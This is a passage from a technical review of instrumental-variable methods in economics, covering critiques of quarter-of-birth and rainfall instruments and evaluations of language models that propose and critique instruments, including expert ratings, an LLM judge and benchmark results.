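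Buckles and Hungerman provided direct evidence on families some seventeen years after the original paper. In *Season of Birth and Later Outcomes*, they analysed birth certificates for about 52 million American births between 1989 and 2001. Women giving birth in winter were younger, less educated and less likely to be married. The shares of mothers who had no high school degree and who were unmarried were each about two percentage points higher in January than in May. Censuses from 1960, 1970 and 1980 showed a similar pattern. This seems to be partly because summer heat reduces conceptions more among poorer women, so fewer of them give birth in spring. When Buckles and Hungerman controlled for family background, the differences in schooling and earnings between birth quarters generally shrank by 25 to 50%.

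Angrist and Krueger had therefore considered the right rival explanation and rejected it based on the evidence they had. A reviewer who asked about parents' status in 1991 would have received a reasonable answer with a citation.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare still defend the instrument, acknowledging both critiques but arguing that allowing for mothers' characteristics does not overturn the 1991 conclusions. Buckles and Hungerman's own figures lend this some support. Adding family controls raised the estimated return from 0.103 to 0.147 in one version and from 0.075 to 0.090 in another, so the controls did not reveal a return below the ordinary regression estimate. But Buckles and Hungerman warn that this is not reassuring, because family background contributes to both the schooling gap and the earnings gap. Controlling for some of it can move the ratio of the two in either direction,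 and the bias could be large even if the estimate did not move. The critique gives good reason to reject the independence assumption but does not establish the true return to schooling.

### Weather

Rainfall can fail the exclusion assumption too, although it looks like a better instrument because nobody chooses it and no family can time it. Researchers have used it to study the effects of farm output, economic growth, migration, pollution and much else, and evidence that it affects one of these can undermine its use as an instrument for another. Suppose one study uses rainfall as an instrument for farm income, to estimate the effect of income on civil conflict, and another uses it as an instrument for migration. If rainfall does affect migration, and migration affects conflict, then rainfall also affects conflict through a route other than farm income. The first stage of the migration study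 is therefore evidence against the conflict study's assumption that rainfall affects conflict only through farm income.

In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon used this reasoning to search for potential exclusion violations. He reviewed 289 social science studies and listed all 194 variables they had linked to weather. Each is a potential violation for any study that uses weather as an instrument for something else. An earlier version of the paper covered 185 studies and found 137 variables.

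A link on the list biases a result only if the variable also affects the outcome, and the bias is proportional to the size of that effect. Mellon therefore added a sensitivity analysis, in which many of the links were large enough to overturn existing results. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a blog post about the earlier version of the paper, argues that a literature claiming dozens of large effects from small causes cannot be right about all of them, because the effects would constantly interfere with one another. If so, some of the 194 links are probably exaggerated or false, which makes the list less alarming but also casts doubt on the weather studies that produced them.

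The post also quotes Gaurav Sood, who thinks studies of brief, local weather changes are less suspect than studies of droughts or climate. Even studies of brief changes have problems, though. Many studies of election-day rain and turnout control for the average weather on that date over the previous decade, but Mellon points out that rain on election day is also correlated with rain over the preceding weeks, which may have affected voters in other ways.

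Similar problems arise with other popular instruments. Gallen and Raymond (2021), in *Broken Instruments*, collected about 960 papers published in well-regarded economics journals between 1995 and 2019 and identified six groups of heavily reused instruments: elevation and bodies of water, sibling structure, ethnic fractionalisation, religion, weather, and immigrant enclaves. These appeared in 317 papers, 86 of them in the five most prestigious journals. Gallen and Raymond note that publishing another paper that uses an instrument does not change whether the instrument is valid, but each new use should make readers less confident that it ever was.

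One example is a study by Brückner and Ciccone, who used rainfall to test whether falls in income lead to democratic change. The theory was that people have less to lose from unrest when they are poor. Brückner later found that rainfall also affects government revenue. A government short of money may be less able to resist change, or may have to accept conditions from foreign lenders. Either could lead to democratic reform even if poverty did not make people more willing to rebel.

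Gallen and Raymond show that controlling for all the variables other studies have linked to an instrument can make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher uses the mix of brothers and sisters in a family as an instrument for family size, to study its effect on how long the children live. Other work finds that family size affects how far children move from home. If intelligence influences both moving and lifespan, then moving is a collider, and controlling for it can invalidate a valid instrument. Gallen and Raymond propose comparing the estimates with and without the extra controls and treating a large change as a warning. When they applied this to two published papers, they found little cause for concern in one and tentative grounds for concern in the other. Heavy reuse of an instrument is therefore a reason to examine a study more closely, but it does not establish that the study is wrong.

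Some researchers have checked individual channels. One study of rainfall and conflict considered whether rain might stop armies from reaching each other, and found that rainfall shocks had no effect on the extent of usable roads. A writer on the World Bank's Development Impact blog was not fully convinced. He based his objection on years of working in Zambia, not on new statistics. A heavy rainy season there could cut off whole districts for months, and he added that bad weather also makes it harder to gather large groups of people.

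Independence can fail for rainfall too. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) points out that neighbouring areas tend to get similar rain. If the outcome also follows a regional trend, rainfall and the outcome can be correlated by chance, and thousands of observations may amount to only a few independent ones. In simulations, standard tests rejected true hypotheses in up to 99% of cases. The paper found the same problem in a study of rain and turnout in Norway by substituting rainfall from days without an election.

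### Re-running many studies at once

Case histories may be misleading because critics choose famous papers. Larger re-analyses cover whole sets of papers, but they mostly examine the statistics and not the arguments that the identifying assumptions are plausible.

*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) replicated 67 articles published in three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2022. The original studies often overstated the strength of their instruments because they treated related observations as independent. For example, people in the same district may all share one value of the instrument, so a survey of thousands may contain only a few dozen separate comparisons. The usual tests also frequently understated the uncertainty of the estimates.

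Lal and colleagues found that the instrumental estimate was significantly larger than the ordinary regression estimate in most of the studies. In observational studies, the ratio between the two was greater when the instrument was weaker, but this pattern did not appear in studies where an experiment supplied the instrument. A direct effect of the instrument on the outcome would produce this pattern, since its bias is γ/π, which grows as the instrument weakens. Lal and colleagues read the pattern as a sign of possible violations of exclusion or independence.

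Selective publication could produce a similar pattern. Weak instruments give noisy estimates, and a noisy estimate has to be large to reach statistical significance. If journals prefer significant results, the inflated estimates they publish would therefore come mainly from weak instruments. This should happen with experiments too, so the absence of the pattern there is some evidence against this explanation, though weaker evidence if the experimental instruments were mostly strong. Some of the estimates could also be large because the instruments affect people with unusually high returns, which Card suggests is often the case in studies of schooling.

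Economics has similar statistical problems. In *Consistency without Inference*, Young (2022) studied 1,309 instrumental regressions from 30 papers in American Economic Association journals. He used simulations based on the published regressions and methods that repeatedly drop or resample observations to see how much the results depend on them. In many of the regressions, a few observations had a large effect on the result, and the errors were not independent and uniform as textbook formulas assume. Together, these features made the tests less reliable and increased the bias of instrumental estimates relative to ordinary regression. Screening instruments by their F statistic gave little information about either problem. The published version also reports that instrumental methods have little statistical power in these papers. A study can therefore fail to support its conclusion even if its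 instrument is valid.

Selective reporting is a further problem, and it shows up in the distribution of published results. A result conventionally counts as significant at the 5% level when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If researchers reported everything they ran, about as many results should fall just above that threshold as just below it. An excess just above it suggests that researchers searched for specifications that gave significant results, or that journals preferred to publish such results. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) applied several tests of this kind to more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals. The problem was particularly bad in studies using instruments and somewhat less so in difference-in-differences studies. Randomised trials and regression discontinuity studies showed less sign of it. The most prestigious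 journals did no better than the others, peer review did not reduce the problem, and there was no improvement over time. In an earlier version covering 13,440 tests from 2015, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that almost 25% of marginally significant claims in instrumental papers were misleading.

Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment on *Methods Matter*, objected that rounding in published tables can artificially push results to one side of a significance threshold. After they corrected for rounding, the evidence of selective reporting at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies. In their reply, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022) noted that the comment had replicated their original results.

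Instruments should be especially prone to this because a researcher can choose the instrument as well as the controls and the sample. Sood gives the example of rain, which can be measured by amount or duration and over areas of different sizes, and suspects that people often pick whichever version gives the highest F-statistic. *Instrument Hacking* shows that choosing the candidate with the most favourable statistics pulls the typical estimate towards the ordinary regression estimate, which the instrument was meant to improve on. When all the candidates are equally strong, the bias grows with the number tried.

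### Why there is no human error rate

None of these studies measures what share of published instruments is invalid. Brodeur and colleagues' 25% is for misleading claims of significance, which can occur with a valid instrument. The pattern in the political science studies could come from a few badly invalid instruments or from many slightly invalid ones. Mellon, like Gallen and Raymond, selected instruments because they were heavily used, so these findings do not carry over to instruments used only once. The share also depends on how large a direct effect counts as too large, since few instruments in social science probably have a direct effect of exactly zero.

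Nobody knows how often economists choose valid instruments, so we cannot say whether agents do so more or less often. The published human studies are more useful for showing how respectable assumptions have failed. In the best-documented failures, the decisive evidence came from outside the original dataset, such as birth certificates and other researchers' findings about rain.

Criticism also came slowly and did not always change what researchers did. Buckles and Hungerman list fifteen papers from 1996 to 2008 that used season of birth as an instrument or argued for its suitability after Bound and colleagues had published their critique. They add that most of the work building on that critique took up its point about weak instruments, while many researchers went on assuming that season of birth was unrelated to family background. About thirteen papers a year still used Gallen and Raymond's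 six groups of instruments, with no significant decline by 2019.

Language models presumably learn from both the confident justifications and the critiques, and a later section covers tests of whether they repeat discredited instruments. Imitating the literature would be a poor guide, since a popular instrument can have many more papers using it than questioning it. Searching the literature is more promising. Mellon's method consists largely of finding every study that links an instrument to something else, which an agent with a search tool could do much faster than a human reviewer. But a search would not have helped a reviewer of the quarter-of-birth study in 1991, because it would have found Lam and Miron's reassuring evidence, and the count of 52 million births that weighs against it did not yet exist.

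## Expert ratings of instruments proposed by a language model

Nobody has a list of instruments known to be valid, so one way to assess the instruments a language model proposes is to ask economists how plausible they are. Han did this for 70 candidate instruments in the October 2026 version of *Mining Causality* and then built a model to imitate the economists' ratings and score thousands more.

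### Prompts that hide the purpose of the search

Han's two role-playing prompts put the assumptions into everyday language and don't mention instruments. For the effect of college on earnings, the first prompt asks the model to answer as a high school graduate and list forty measurable factors that fit relevance and exclusion. The second gives the graduate particular characteristics and expresses a version of independence by asking which of the forty factors are not associated with innate ability, personality or school quality.

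Han argues that two simple questions are easier for a model than one complicated question, and that they let the researcher inspect the intermediate list. Han uses role-play because confounding usually arises from people's own choices, and hides the search for instruments because a model told about it tends to repeat the ones in textbooks. When Han asked GPT-4 directly for instruments and then for its sources, it cited well-known papers that had proposed them. After the role-play, it said it had no specific sources and, when pressed, cited research on how students make decisions. However, a model's account of its own sources may not be accurate, and GPT-4 still proposed distance to college and compulsory schooling laws, which are textbook instruments, when the purpose was hidden.

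The prompts covered six settings:

- the effect of college attendance on earnings
- the effect of years of schooling on earnings
- the effect of price on demand at a fish market
- the effect of labour and capital on a manufacturer's output
- the effect of fellow farmers on the adoption of new technology in an Indian village
- the effect of peers on teenage smoking in urban Indonesia

Han reports the first run in each setting without editing. A run took less than a minute in the settings where Han reports a time.

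### What GPT-4 proposed

Some of the proposals are sensible. For the fish market, GPT-4 suggested fuel costs, which raise the price of fish without obviously changing how much fish people want to eat. It dropped labour costs from its final list, and the reason it gave when prompted was that sellers can adjust them in response to demand. For manufacturers, it left out input prices, an instrument that economists have criticised. It missed the size of farmers' landholdings, which researchers had used as an instrument to study technology adoption in India. The argument for that instrument depends on the history of particular villages, and Han suggests giving the model such details in advance.

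The reasons are often weaker than the proposals. GPT-4's reason for proposing distance to college was that it is "purely geographical and independent of personal attributes", but families choose where to live. Data from Card's college-proximity study also suggest that the argument is too simple. *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) reduced schooling and earnings to two levels each and found that, without control variables, the data failed a test that any valid instrument must pass. *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model* (2016) rejected the instrument with only work experience as a control, but found it compatible with the data given a fuller set of controls. Reducing schooling to two levels can cause such a failure, so distance may still be a valid instrument for years of schooling. But the case for it seems to depend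 on the controls, which GPT-4's reason doesn't mention.

Other reasons don't address the condition the instrument had to meet. The college prompt ruled out factors associated with school quality, yet GPT-4 chose library size, campus facilities and classroom technology, all of which are arguably measures of school quality. It justified library size by saying that the institution's funding and priorities determine it. That makes library size independent of any one student's decisions, but a well-funded college may also teach better. A more basic problem is that people who never enrolled have no campus, so a researcher would have to assign them one, such as the nearest.

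In the fish market example, the wording of the prompt may partly explain the error. GPT-4 was asked for factors "not influenced by" market conditions or customers' characteristics, whereas exclusion requires that a factor influence demand only through the price. GPT-4 proposed general economic conditions, which the fish market does not control. But a recession changes what customers can afford, and GPT-4 itself wrote that economic conditions affect overall spending. For teenage smoking, it proposed school smoking policies because they apply to all students. If so, they also apply to the teenager whose smoking is the outcome, and therefore affect that outcome directly.

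It is also hard to establish whether a proposed instrument is new. Han includes local unemployment among the apparently new instruments for years of schooling, but Heckman, Lochner and Todd had already discussed it as an instrument for college attendance.

### Religion and parents' education

In one of its clearest mistakes, GPT-4 proposed religious affiliation and parents' education as instruments, even though both were already controls in the prompt. Spotting this requires no knowledge of labour markets. The second college prompt describes the student as a Catholic, Asian woman from California whose parents have a college education and whose family income is $10,000 a year. These details stand in for control variables, which Han recommends specifying by giving them particular values. Han lists religion and parental education among the controls for this setting.

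An instrument has to vary among the people being compared. Catholic students with college-educated parents all have the same value of both instruments, so the ratio estimator has no second group to compare and there is no first stage. Two-stage least squares has the same problem if the regression fully controls for both variables, because the instruments then have no variation left to predict college attendance.

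The researcher could remove them from the controls, but would then have to defend independence across the whole population. GPT-4's reason for parents' education was that it "precedes the student's own choices and abilities", but it can still be related to them. Educated parents may pass on ability, money and useful connections, each of which could raise earnings.

Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) make the same objection in *An Evaluation of Instrumental Variable Strategies*, which studies Catholic schools. They warn that parents' education probably affects outcomes through other things parents do for their children, and that student-body characteristics and school policies are poor instruments because they are likely to be related to a school's effectiveness. They also examined religious affiliation as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school. In one dataset, it implied that Catholic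 schooling raised the chance of graduating from high school by 34 percentage points, although 84% of the sample graduated. They concluded that none of the instruments they examined was useful in the available data. They studied Catholic schooling rather than college, but religion could be related to family and neighbourhood in either case.

GPT-4's proposal could refer to finer differences, such as whether one parent or both had a degree, but nothing in its explanation indicates this. Human researchers have also used family background as an instrument, which is why Han labels parents' education as established. The disguise may also have contributed to the mistake, because the prompt doesn't identify the student's characteristics as controls, so they look like ordinary details about a character. A newer model might avoid the mistake, and an overseer could catch it by comparing the list of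 controls with the list of proposed instruments.

### What nine economists thought

Nine empirical economists each rated all 70 candidates and could see GPT-4's reasons for them. They scored each candidate's validity from 1 (least valid) to 5 (most valid), and how likely it was to already exist in the literature from 1 (most novel) to 5 (most established). For each setting, Han used the average validity of candidates with an established score of 5 as the benchmark. A candidate counts as a novel success if its average validity is at least as high as the benchmark, either among the economists who gave it an established score of 1 or among those who gave it a 2.

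| Setting | Candidates | Validity when rated most novel (1) | Validity when rated 2 | Benchmark: validity when rated most established (5) | Novel candidates at or above benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College attendance | 14 | 1.87 | 2.23 | 2.63 | 3 |
| Years of schooling | 7 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 3.19 | 2 |
| Fish demand | 12 | 1.92 | 2.39 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Manufacturing output | 16 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 3.72 | 1 |
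| Farm technology | 10 | 2.36 | 2.26 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Teenage smoking | 11 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 10 |

Han concludes that GPT-4 can find instruments that experts consider both novel and at least as valid as established ones. Twenty-one instruments met this standard. But the established candidates' average validity ratings ranged from only 2.00 to 3.72 out of 5 across settings, so an instrument can match them and still be rated low. Ten of the 21 come from the smoking setting, where the established average is 2.00. Academic performance qualifies there with a score of exactly 2.00, and only four of the ten reach 3, the midpoint of the scale. If the threshold in every setting were 3.72, as it is in manufacturing, only four of the 21 would qualify: fuel costs, import tariffs, exchange rates and access to credit.

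The benchmark also comes from the same 70 candidates, so it reflects whichever established instruments GPT-4 happened to propose, not the best human work. In the smoking setting, for example, some studies use the characteristics of friends' friends as instruments. GPT-4 generated some candidates of this kind in the first step but eliminated most of them in the second, so the eliminated ones could not raise the benchmark.

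The small number of ratings is a further problem. Each candidate received nine validity ratings, which the analysis groups by the novelty score that the same economist gave. With five possible novelty scores, each group has fewer than two ratings on average. A candidate can therefore qualify because one or two economists thought it both new and valid, whatever the others thought. It also gets two chances to qualify, one among economists who gave it a 1 for novelty and another among those who gave it a 2. With 70 candidates, we would expect some to qualify by luck.

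Fuel costs scored 4.00, one of the highest ratings among the novel candidates, but Han acknowledges that supply-side costs are a standard kind of instrument for demand. The economists who considered fuel costs novel may have known less about demand estimation than their colleagues.

### A model trained to imitate the economists

To compare ways of prompting, Han needed ratings for 6,000 more candidates, far too many for another survey, so Han built a judge, a language model that scores candidates in place of the experts. First, a statistical model adjusted the experts' scores for how lenient each expert was and pulled noisy scores towards the average for their setting. GPT-5 then received the definition of a valid instrument, a description of the setting and the expert-rated candidates from that setting as examples, and scored new candidates from 1 to 5. Finally, a calibration step converted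 those scores to the experts' scale. For validity, scores of 1 to 5 become 1.95, 2.34, 2.73, 3.11 and 3.50, so no candidate can receive more than 3.50.

Han tested the judge by holding out each expert-rated candidate in turn and having it predict the score. Its validity scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the adjusted expert scores. After calibration, they were off by 0.27 points on average, compared with 0.33 for a rule that gives every candidate the average for its setting. The improvement for novelty was larger, from 0.44 with the rule to 0.30 with the judge. The judge therefore predicts fairly well what economists consider established, but improves less on a simple average when it predicts what they consider valid.

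The comparison covered five strategies. Two used role-play, in one step or two. The other three gave the model the definition of an instrument and asked directly for instruments, in one step, in two steps, or in one step with a request for new ideas. GPT-4o ran each strategy ten times in each of the six settings and produced 20 candidates per run. Another model rewrote the candidates in a standard format so the judge could not tell from the layout which strategy had produced them.

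| Strategy | Average validity | Novel | Established | Groups of novel candidates at or above the strategy's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, two steps | 2.54 | 34% | 23% | 60 |
| Role-play, one step | 2.56 | 31% | 21% | 26 |
| Direct, two steps | 2.74 | 18% | 44% | 2 |
| Direct, one step | 2.77 | 7% | 51% | 0 |
| Direct, one step, asked for novelty | 2.80 | 9% | 41% | 4 |

Role-play clearly produces more candidates that the judge considers novel, while asking for novelty has a much smaller effect. The difference in average validity is small and mostly reflects the larger share of established instruments in the direct lists. Among novel candidates, average validity is about 2.5 whichever strategy produced them.

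The last column exaggerates the advantage of role-play, because each strategy has its own benchmark. For years of schooling, the established candidates averaged 2.28 under two-step role-play and 2.88 under two-step direct prompting. School Wi-Fi quality, annual field trips and sports team success each score 2.34, so they pass only the lower benchmark. Across all settings, 35 of the 60 groups average 2.34, which corresponds to a 2 out of 5 from the judge. Han notes that many of them have only modest validity.

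A common threshold gives a fairer comparison. In 75% of runs, two-step role-play produced at least one novel candidate that the judge scored 3 or higher, compared with 60% for one-step role-play and 27 to 42% for the direct strategies. Han favours this measure because a researcher needs only one valid instrument. But a list of twenty candidates with one valid instrument helps only if someone can identify it. A score of 3 from the judge also corresponds to 2.73 on the experts' scale.

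Han also checked whether data exist for the better candidates from two-step role-play, which fell into 47 groups. A model with web search found datasets for 30 groups, though most contained only a proxy for the candidate. A second model visited the web pages for 42 reported datasets, confirmed 32, rated eight plausible and rejected two.

### What an adversary changed

Han also gave GPT-4's lists to a second model acting as an adversary. This model was given the purpose of the search and argued against each candidate, and the first model then revised its list. Some of the objections were good. For example, bad weather can keep customers away from the fish market, which directly affects demand, so the first model replaced local weather with global climate patterns such as El Niño. In the college setting, it kept the candidates based on distance and transport but replaced library size and classroom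 technology with the share of renewable energy used on campus, the number of green spaces and campus medical facilities.

Han considers the revised answers more sophisticated but notes that many of the variables now look like weak instruments. Few students, for example, probably choose college because of its renewable energy. The bias is γ/π, so a revision that reduces the direct effect (γ) and the instrument's strength (π) by the same proportion leaves the bias unchanged and makes the estimate less precise. El Niño has a similar drawback, because it changes slowly and affects the whole market at once, so it provides little variation to explain daily prices.

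The revision prompt also requires the first model to produce a list. Han explains that the model might otherwise reject every candidate. For some questions, though, rejecting every candidate is correct, and this procedure makes a researcher less likely to get that answer.

### The case for a wider search

Han presents this as a way to find ideas for a researcher to evaluate. A model can search quickly and systematically while adapting to the details of a setting. Its suggestions can point researchers towards areas they had not considered, and a longer list makes it more likely that data exist for at least one candidate. If no data exist, the list can guide data collection or suggest an experiment. Having several instruments for the same treatment also allows overidentification tests, although instruments that share a flaw can all pass. Arguing with the model can help researchers strengthen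 or abandon their justifications. Han describes the lists as "far from absolute" and leaves the choice of design to a human.

This is a reasonable case for using a model to brainstorm. A bad suggestion does little harm if a knowledgeable person rejects it, and human researchers also begin with ideas that don't work. The same approach may be safer for regression discontinuity, where Han asked GPT-4 for eligibility rules with exact cutoffs. Official documents can confirm whether a cutoff exists, and Han used them to correct some entries. Researchers still have to judge whether outcomes would change smoothly across the cutoff.

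But a wider search also makes it easier for a researcher to select a result. Medeiros (2026), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing*, warns that a model can propose 200 candidate instruments in a morning, leaving no record of how many comparisons the researcher made. He recommends registering the search procedure in advance, reporting how many candidates survived each stage, and testing ideas on data that were not used to generate them. Fresh data would expose a first stage that was strong only by luck, but not an instrument's direct effect on the outcome, which would be present in both samples.

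The survey cannot fill that gap, because it measures how plausible an instrument seems to economists. Quarter of birth seemed plausible to many economists for years, and economists surveyed in the early 1990s might well have rated it highly. Han accepts that there is no ground truth for validity and that the alternative is to compare "more compelling narratives or less compelling ones". Medeiros regards human labels in general as estimates that researchers should report alongside the rate of agreement between raters. Han does not report that rate for the nine economists.

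The judge adds no independent evidence of validity. If the economists overrated variables that sound institutional, such as graduation requirements or import tariffs, the judge would have learned from their scores to do the same, and would repeat the error across 6,000 candidates. *IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which describes Han's work as the closest to its own, notes that it is hard to assess the plausibility of a language model's hypotheses, especially when another language model is the judge. The proposing model and the judge may also share mistakes that no economist in the survey would have made, a possibility that a later section examines.

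## Tests with known answers: recovering good designs and rejecting discredited ones

Nobody knew which of Han's 70 candidates were valid, but other researchers have built tests with known answers. Some tests use instruments that researchers have accepted or discredited in published work. Others use simulated data, for which the researchers know what a correct analysis should produce. However, published answers can be wrong, and simulated data usually have the identification assumption built in.

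### How IV Co-Scientist works

IV Co-Scientist uses one language model in several roles. For a given treatment and outcome, one agent lists five candidate instruments and another lists five possible confounders. An exclusion critic then judges whether each candidate instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment, and an independence critic judges whether it is unrelated to the listed confounders. A candidate survives only if both critics accept it.

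Han hid the purpose of the search, but Sheth and colleagues told the model to act as an economist and asked it directly for instruments. The published prompts for both critics end by asking for the answer in the form "Answer = [Valid]" and give no equivalent for a rejection. This wording may have made the critics more lenient, though they still rejected many candidates.

### Recovering accepted instruments

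Sheth and colleagues first tested whether the system could find instruments that researchers already use. The test covered the effects of military service on earnings, education on wages, housing on crime, healthcare on mortality, and migration on wages. For each effect, they compared the surviving candidates with an instrument from a published study.

They report two scores between 0 and 1. The "exact match" score measures how similar the wording of the candidate instrument is to that of the published one, according to software that compares the meanings of texts. The "conceptual match" score is another language model's rating of how closely the two correspond in causal terms. Neither score is the share of instruments recovered, so GPT-4o's exact match of 0.74 for military service doesn't mean that it succeeded about three times in four.

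GPT-4o, o3-mini and QwQ all had a conceptual match of 1.00 for military service and for education, but between 0.53 and 0.83 for housing and migration. The military service and education questions are textbook examples, so the models' familiarity with them may explain part of the difference.

The education question also shows a weakness in the answer key. Sheth and colleagues took the question from a 2005 article about quarter of birth, so the models apparently got credit for proposing something close to an instrument that Buckles and Hungerman have given good reason to reject.

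### Rejecting discredited instruments

The second test used five instruments that Sheth and colleagues describe as discredited. Four are based on rain, which researchers had used to study the effects of economic output on conflict, church attendance on crime, turnout on party vote shares, and protests on consumer prices. The fifth is Mendelian randomisation, used for the effect of body mass index on blood pressure. This is an odd choice, because Mendelian randomisation is a general method that can use many genetic variants, and the cited source reviews its estimators. The test therefore mostly shows whether models know that rain is a suspect instrument, as Mellon's review argues.

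Each model first proposed its own instruments. Sheth and colleagues then added the discredited instrument to its list, whether or not the model had suggested it, and passed the list to the critics. The models themselves suggested the discredited instrument in 21 of 25 combinations of model and question.

The critics' results are harder to interpret because the paper labels them inconsistently. The results table gives each critic a 0 or a 1, and an arrow in the column heading indicates that lower is better, so a 1 should be a miss. But the caption and a sentence in the text imply that a 1 is a catch. The discussion of the results fits the arrow better. It describes the critics' role as vital and GPT-4o's critic as often able to reject flawed instruments, yet that critic caught only one of five if a 1 is a catch. Overall, the critics caught 16 of 25 if a 1 is a miss, and nine if it is a catch.

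| Model | Discredited instruments proposed (of 5) | Caught by its critics (of 5) | Proposed and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| QwQ | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 16 | 7 |

In 14 of the 21 cases where a model proposed a discredited instrument, the same model rejected it when acting as a critic. The models therefore often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when proposing. This is a good reason to run a separate critic, although the critics missed a third of the bad proposals.

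The rejection test includes only bad instruments, so a critic that rejected everything would score perfectly. The recovery test is somewhat reassuring because candidates resembling accepted instruments survived. But Sheth and colleagues don't report how often the critics reject a sound instrument, which a researcher would need to know to interpret a rejection.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

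Sheth and colleagues then let the system choose its own questions from Gapminder, a collection of more than 500 social, economic and health indicators for over 200 countries and territories. The system works in steps:

1. A filter keeps pairs of indicators with a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value.
2. An agent selects pairs that a researcher or policymaker would care about.
3. Another agent judges which indicator causes the other. The pair stays only if a statistical test, which checks whether past values of one help predict the other, gives the same direction.
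4. The proposer and critics produce a list of instruments.
5. A final agent looks for a Gapminder indicator to represent each surviving instrument. If it finds none for a question, the system proposes new instruments.

The critics therefore judge an idea, such as investment in sewers, before the system chooses a variable to represent it. The published procedure does not send that variable back to the critics, although a loose proxy could violate the exclusion restriction even if the original idea did not.

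The paper reports results for five questions, including the effect of sanitation on child mortality. The first-stage F statistics ranged from 10.3 to 19.8. These meet the old rule of thumb but are far below the 104.7 that Lee and colleagues require for the usual confidence interval.

With no accepted answers to compare against, Sheth and colleagues measured agreement. Their consistency score is

|β̂(Z₁) − β̂(Z₂)| / |β̂(R₁) − β̂(R₂)|,

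where Z₁ and Z₂ are two instruments proposed by the system, R₁ and R₂ are two randomly chosen indicators, and β̂ is the effect estimated with each. A score below 1 means that the proposed instruments agree more closely than the random ones. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, so the gap between estimates was roughly half as large.

For GPT-4o's instruments, they also compared the result for each question with 2,000 random pairs.

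| Question | Consistency score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitation and child mortality | 0.508 | 0.033 |
| Income and carbon emissions | 0.524 | 0.048 |
| Poverty and cholesterol | 0.532 | 0.051 |
| Female literacy and number of children | 0.518 | 0.061 |
| GDP and health | 0.515 | 0.072 |

Only two of the five p-values are below 0.05, but five values this low would be unlikely if the instruments agreed no better than random pairs, so the agreement is probably real. It doesn't show that the instruments are valid, though. Many random indicators will be weak instruments, which give erratic estimates, so two strong but invalid instruments could easily agree better than a random pair.

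Instruments that share a bias also agree, as the paper's own algebra confirms. The expected squared difference between two estimates is

Var₁ + Var₂ + (Bias₁ − Bias₂)²,

where Var is the variance of each estimate, so equal biases cancel. The paper nevertheless concludes that a low score implies low bias. For GDP and health, GPT-4o's critics accepted distance to a port and global commodity prices. Both affect how much a country earns from trade, and trade can also bring in medicines and medical equipment. If it does, both estimates could exaggerate the effect of GDP while agreeing with each other.

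The same problem affects how Sheth and colleagues tuned the system. When they raised the number of listed confounders from five to ten, the independence critic became stricter, the F statistic fell from 14.3 to 13.6, and the consistency score barely changed. They concluded that the stricter check was excessive. But neither the F statistic nor the consistency score measures independence, so the extra rejections may have been correct.

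### Matching published designs

CausalReasoningBenchmark uses published studies as its answer key and covers several research designs. Sawarni and colleagues wrote 174 questions about 139 datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. The model receives a question, a dataset and a description of the variables. It must specify the design in full, including the treatment, outcome, controls and any instrument or cutoff, and then estimate the effect.

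Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3, which could run Python code. It chose the right family of designs in 81.0% of cases but got every part of the specification right in only 37.9%.

| Design | Fully correct | Right family | Median error in the estimate | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | 11.4% | 95.5% | 21.0% | 44 |
| Regression adjustment | 30.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% | 40 |
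| Instruments | 36.4% | 86.4% | 50.1% | 22 |
| Difference-in-differences | 59.7% | 94.0% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Randomised trial | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| All | 37.9% | 81.0% | 13.5% | 174 |

Some of the failures are disputes about labels. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right family but labeled the result a local average treatment effect instead of the conditional average treatment effect listed in the answer key. Sawarni and colleagues reserve the first term for effects on compliers, but many researchers also use "local" for an effect at a cutoff.

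Another 24 failures come from one study of home visits to infants. GPT-5.3 classified it as a randomised trial and used no controls, whereas the answer key adjusts for 25 recorded characteristics. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the questions caused the error. The answer may instead reflect training data about the original programme, which was a randomised trial. The version that researchers commonly use to test causal methods omits part of the treated group, so the comparison is no longer random.

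Without those 24 questions, the fully correct share would be 44%. If we also did not count the 28 label errors, the share would be at most 63%. Neither change affects the score for instruments, where GPT-5.3 got eight of 22 questions fully right. Most of the other 14 answers had errors in the controls, and nine of them had an error in the fields specific to instruments. The remaining 13 of the 22 answers had no error in those fields, so GPT-5.3 named the published instrument in at least 13 questions.

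One question GPT-5.3 got wrong was whether having more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. The treatment is the share of a man's siblings who are female. The published study controls for the number of siblings and uses the sex of his next-younger sibling as an instrument, since that sibling's sex is close to random and a girl raises the share of sisters. GPT-5.3 identified the right treatment and outcome but chose regression adjustment instead of an instrument. That choice relies on the assumption that, given the controls, the share of sisters is unrelated to unmeasured causes of men's attitudes. The assumption would be false if, for example, parents with traditional views were more likely to keep having children until they had a son.

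The published design also depends on the debatable assumption that having a next-younger sister affects a man's attitudes only by raising the share of his siblings who are girls. But boys may spend more time with the sibling closest to them in age, so a sister in that position could have an additional effect. Sawarni and colleagues state this assumption and accept it in their scoring.

A match with the answer key shows that a model can reconstruct what researchers did, not that the assumption is true. Of the 22 instrument questions, 19 come from a set of 67 political science studies. Lal and colleagues re-analysed that set and found signs of possible violations of exclusion or independence. Sawarni and colleagues selected studies whose designs they considered clear and defensible, but they acknowledge that a question may have other defensible answers.

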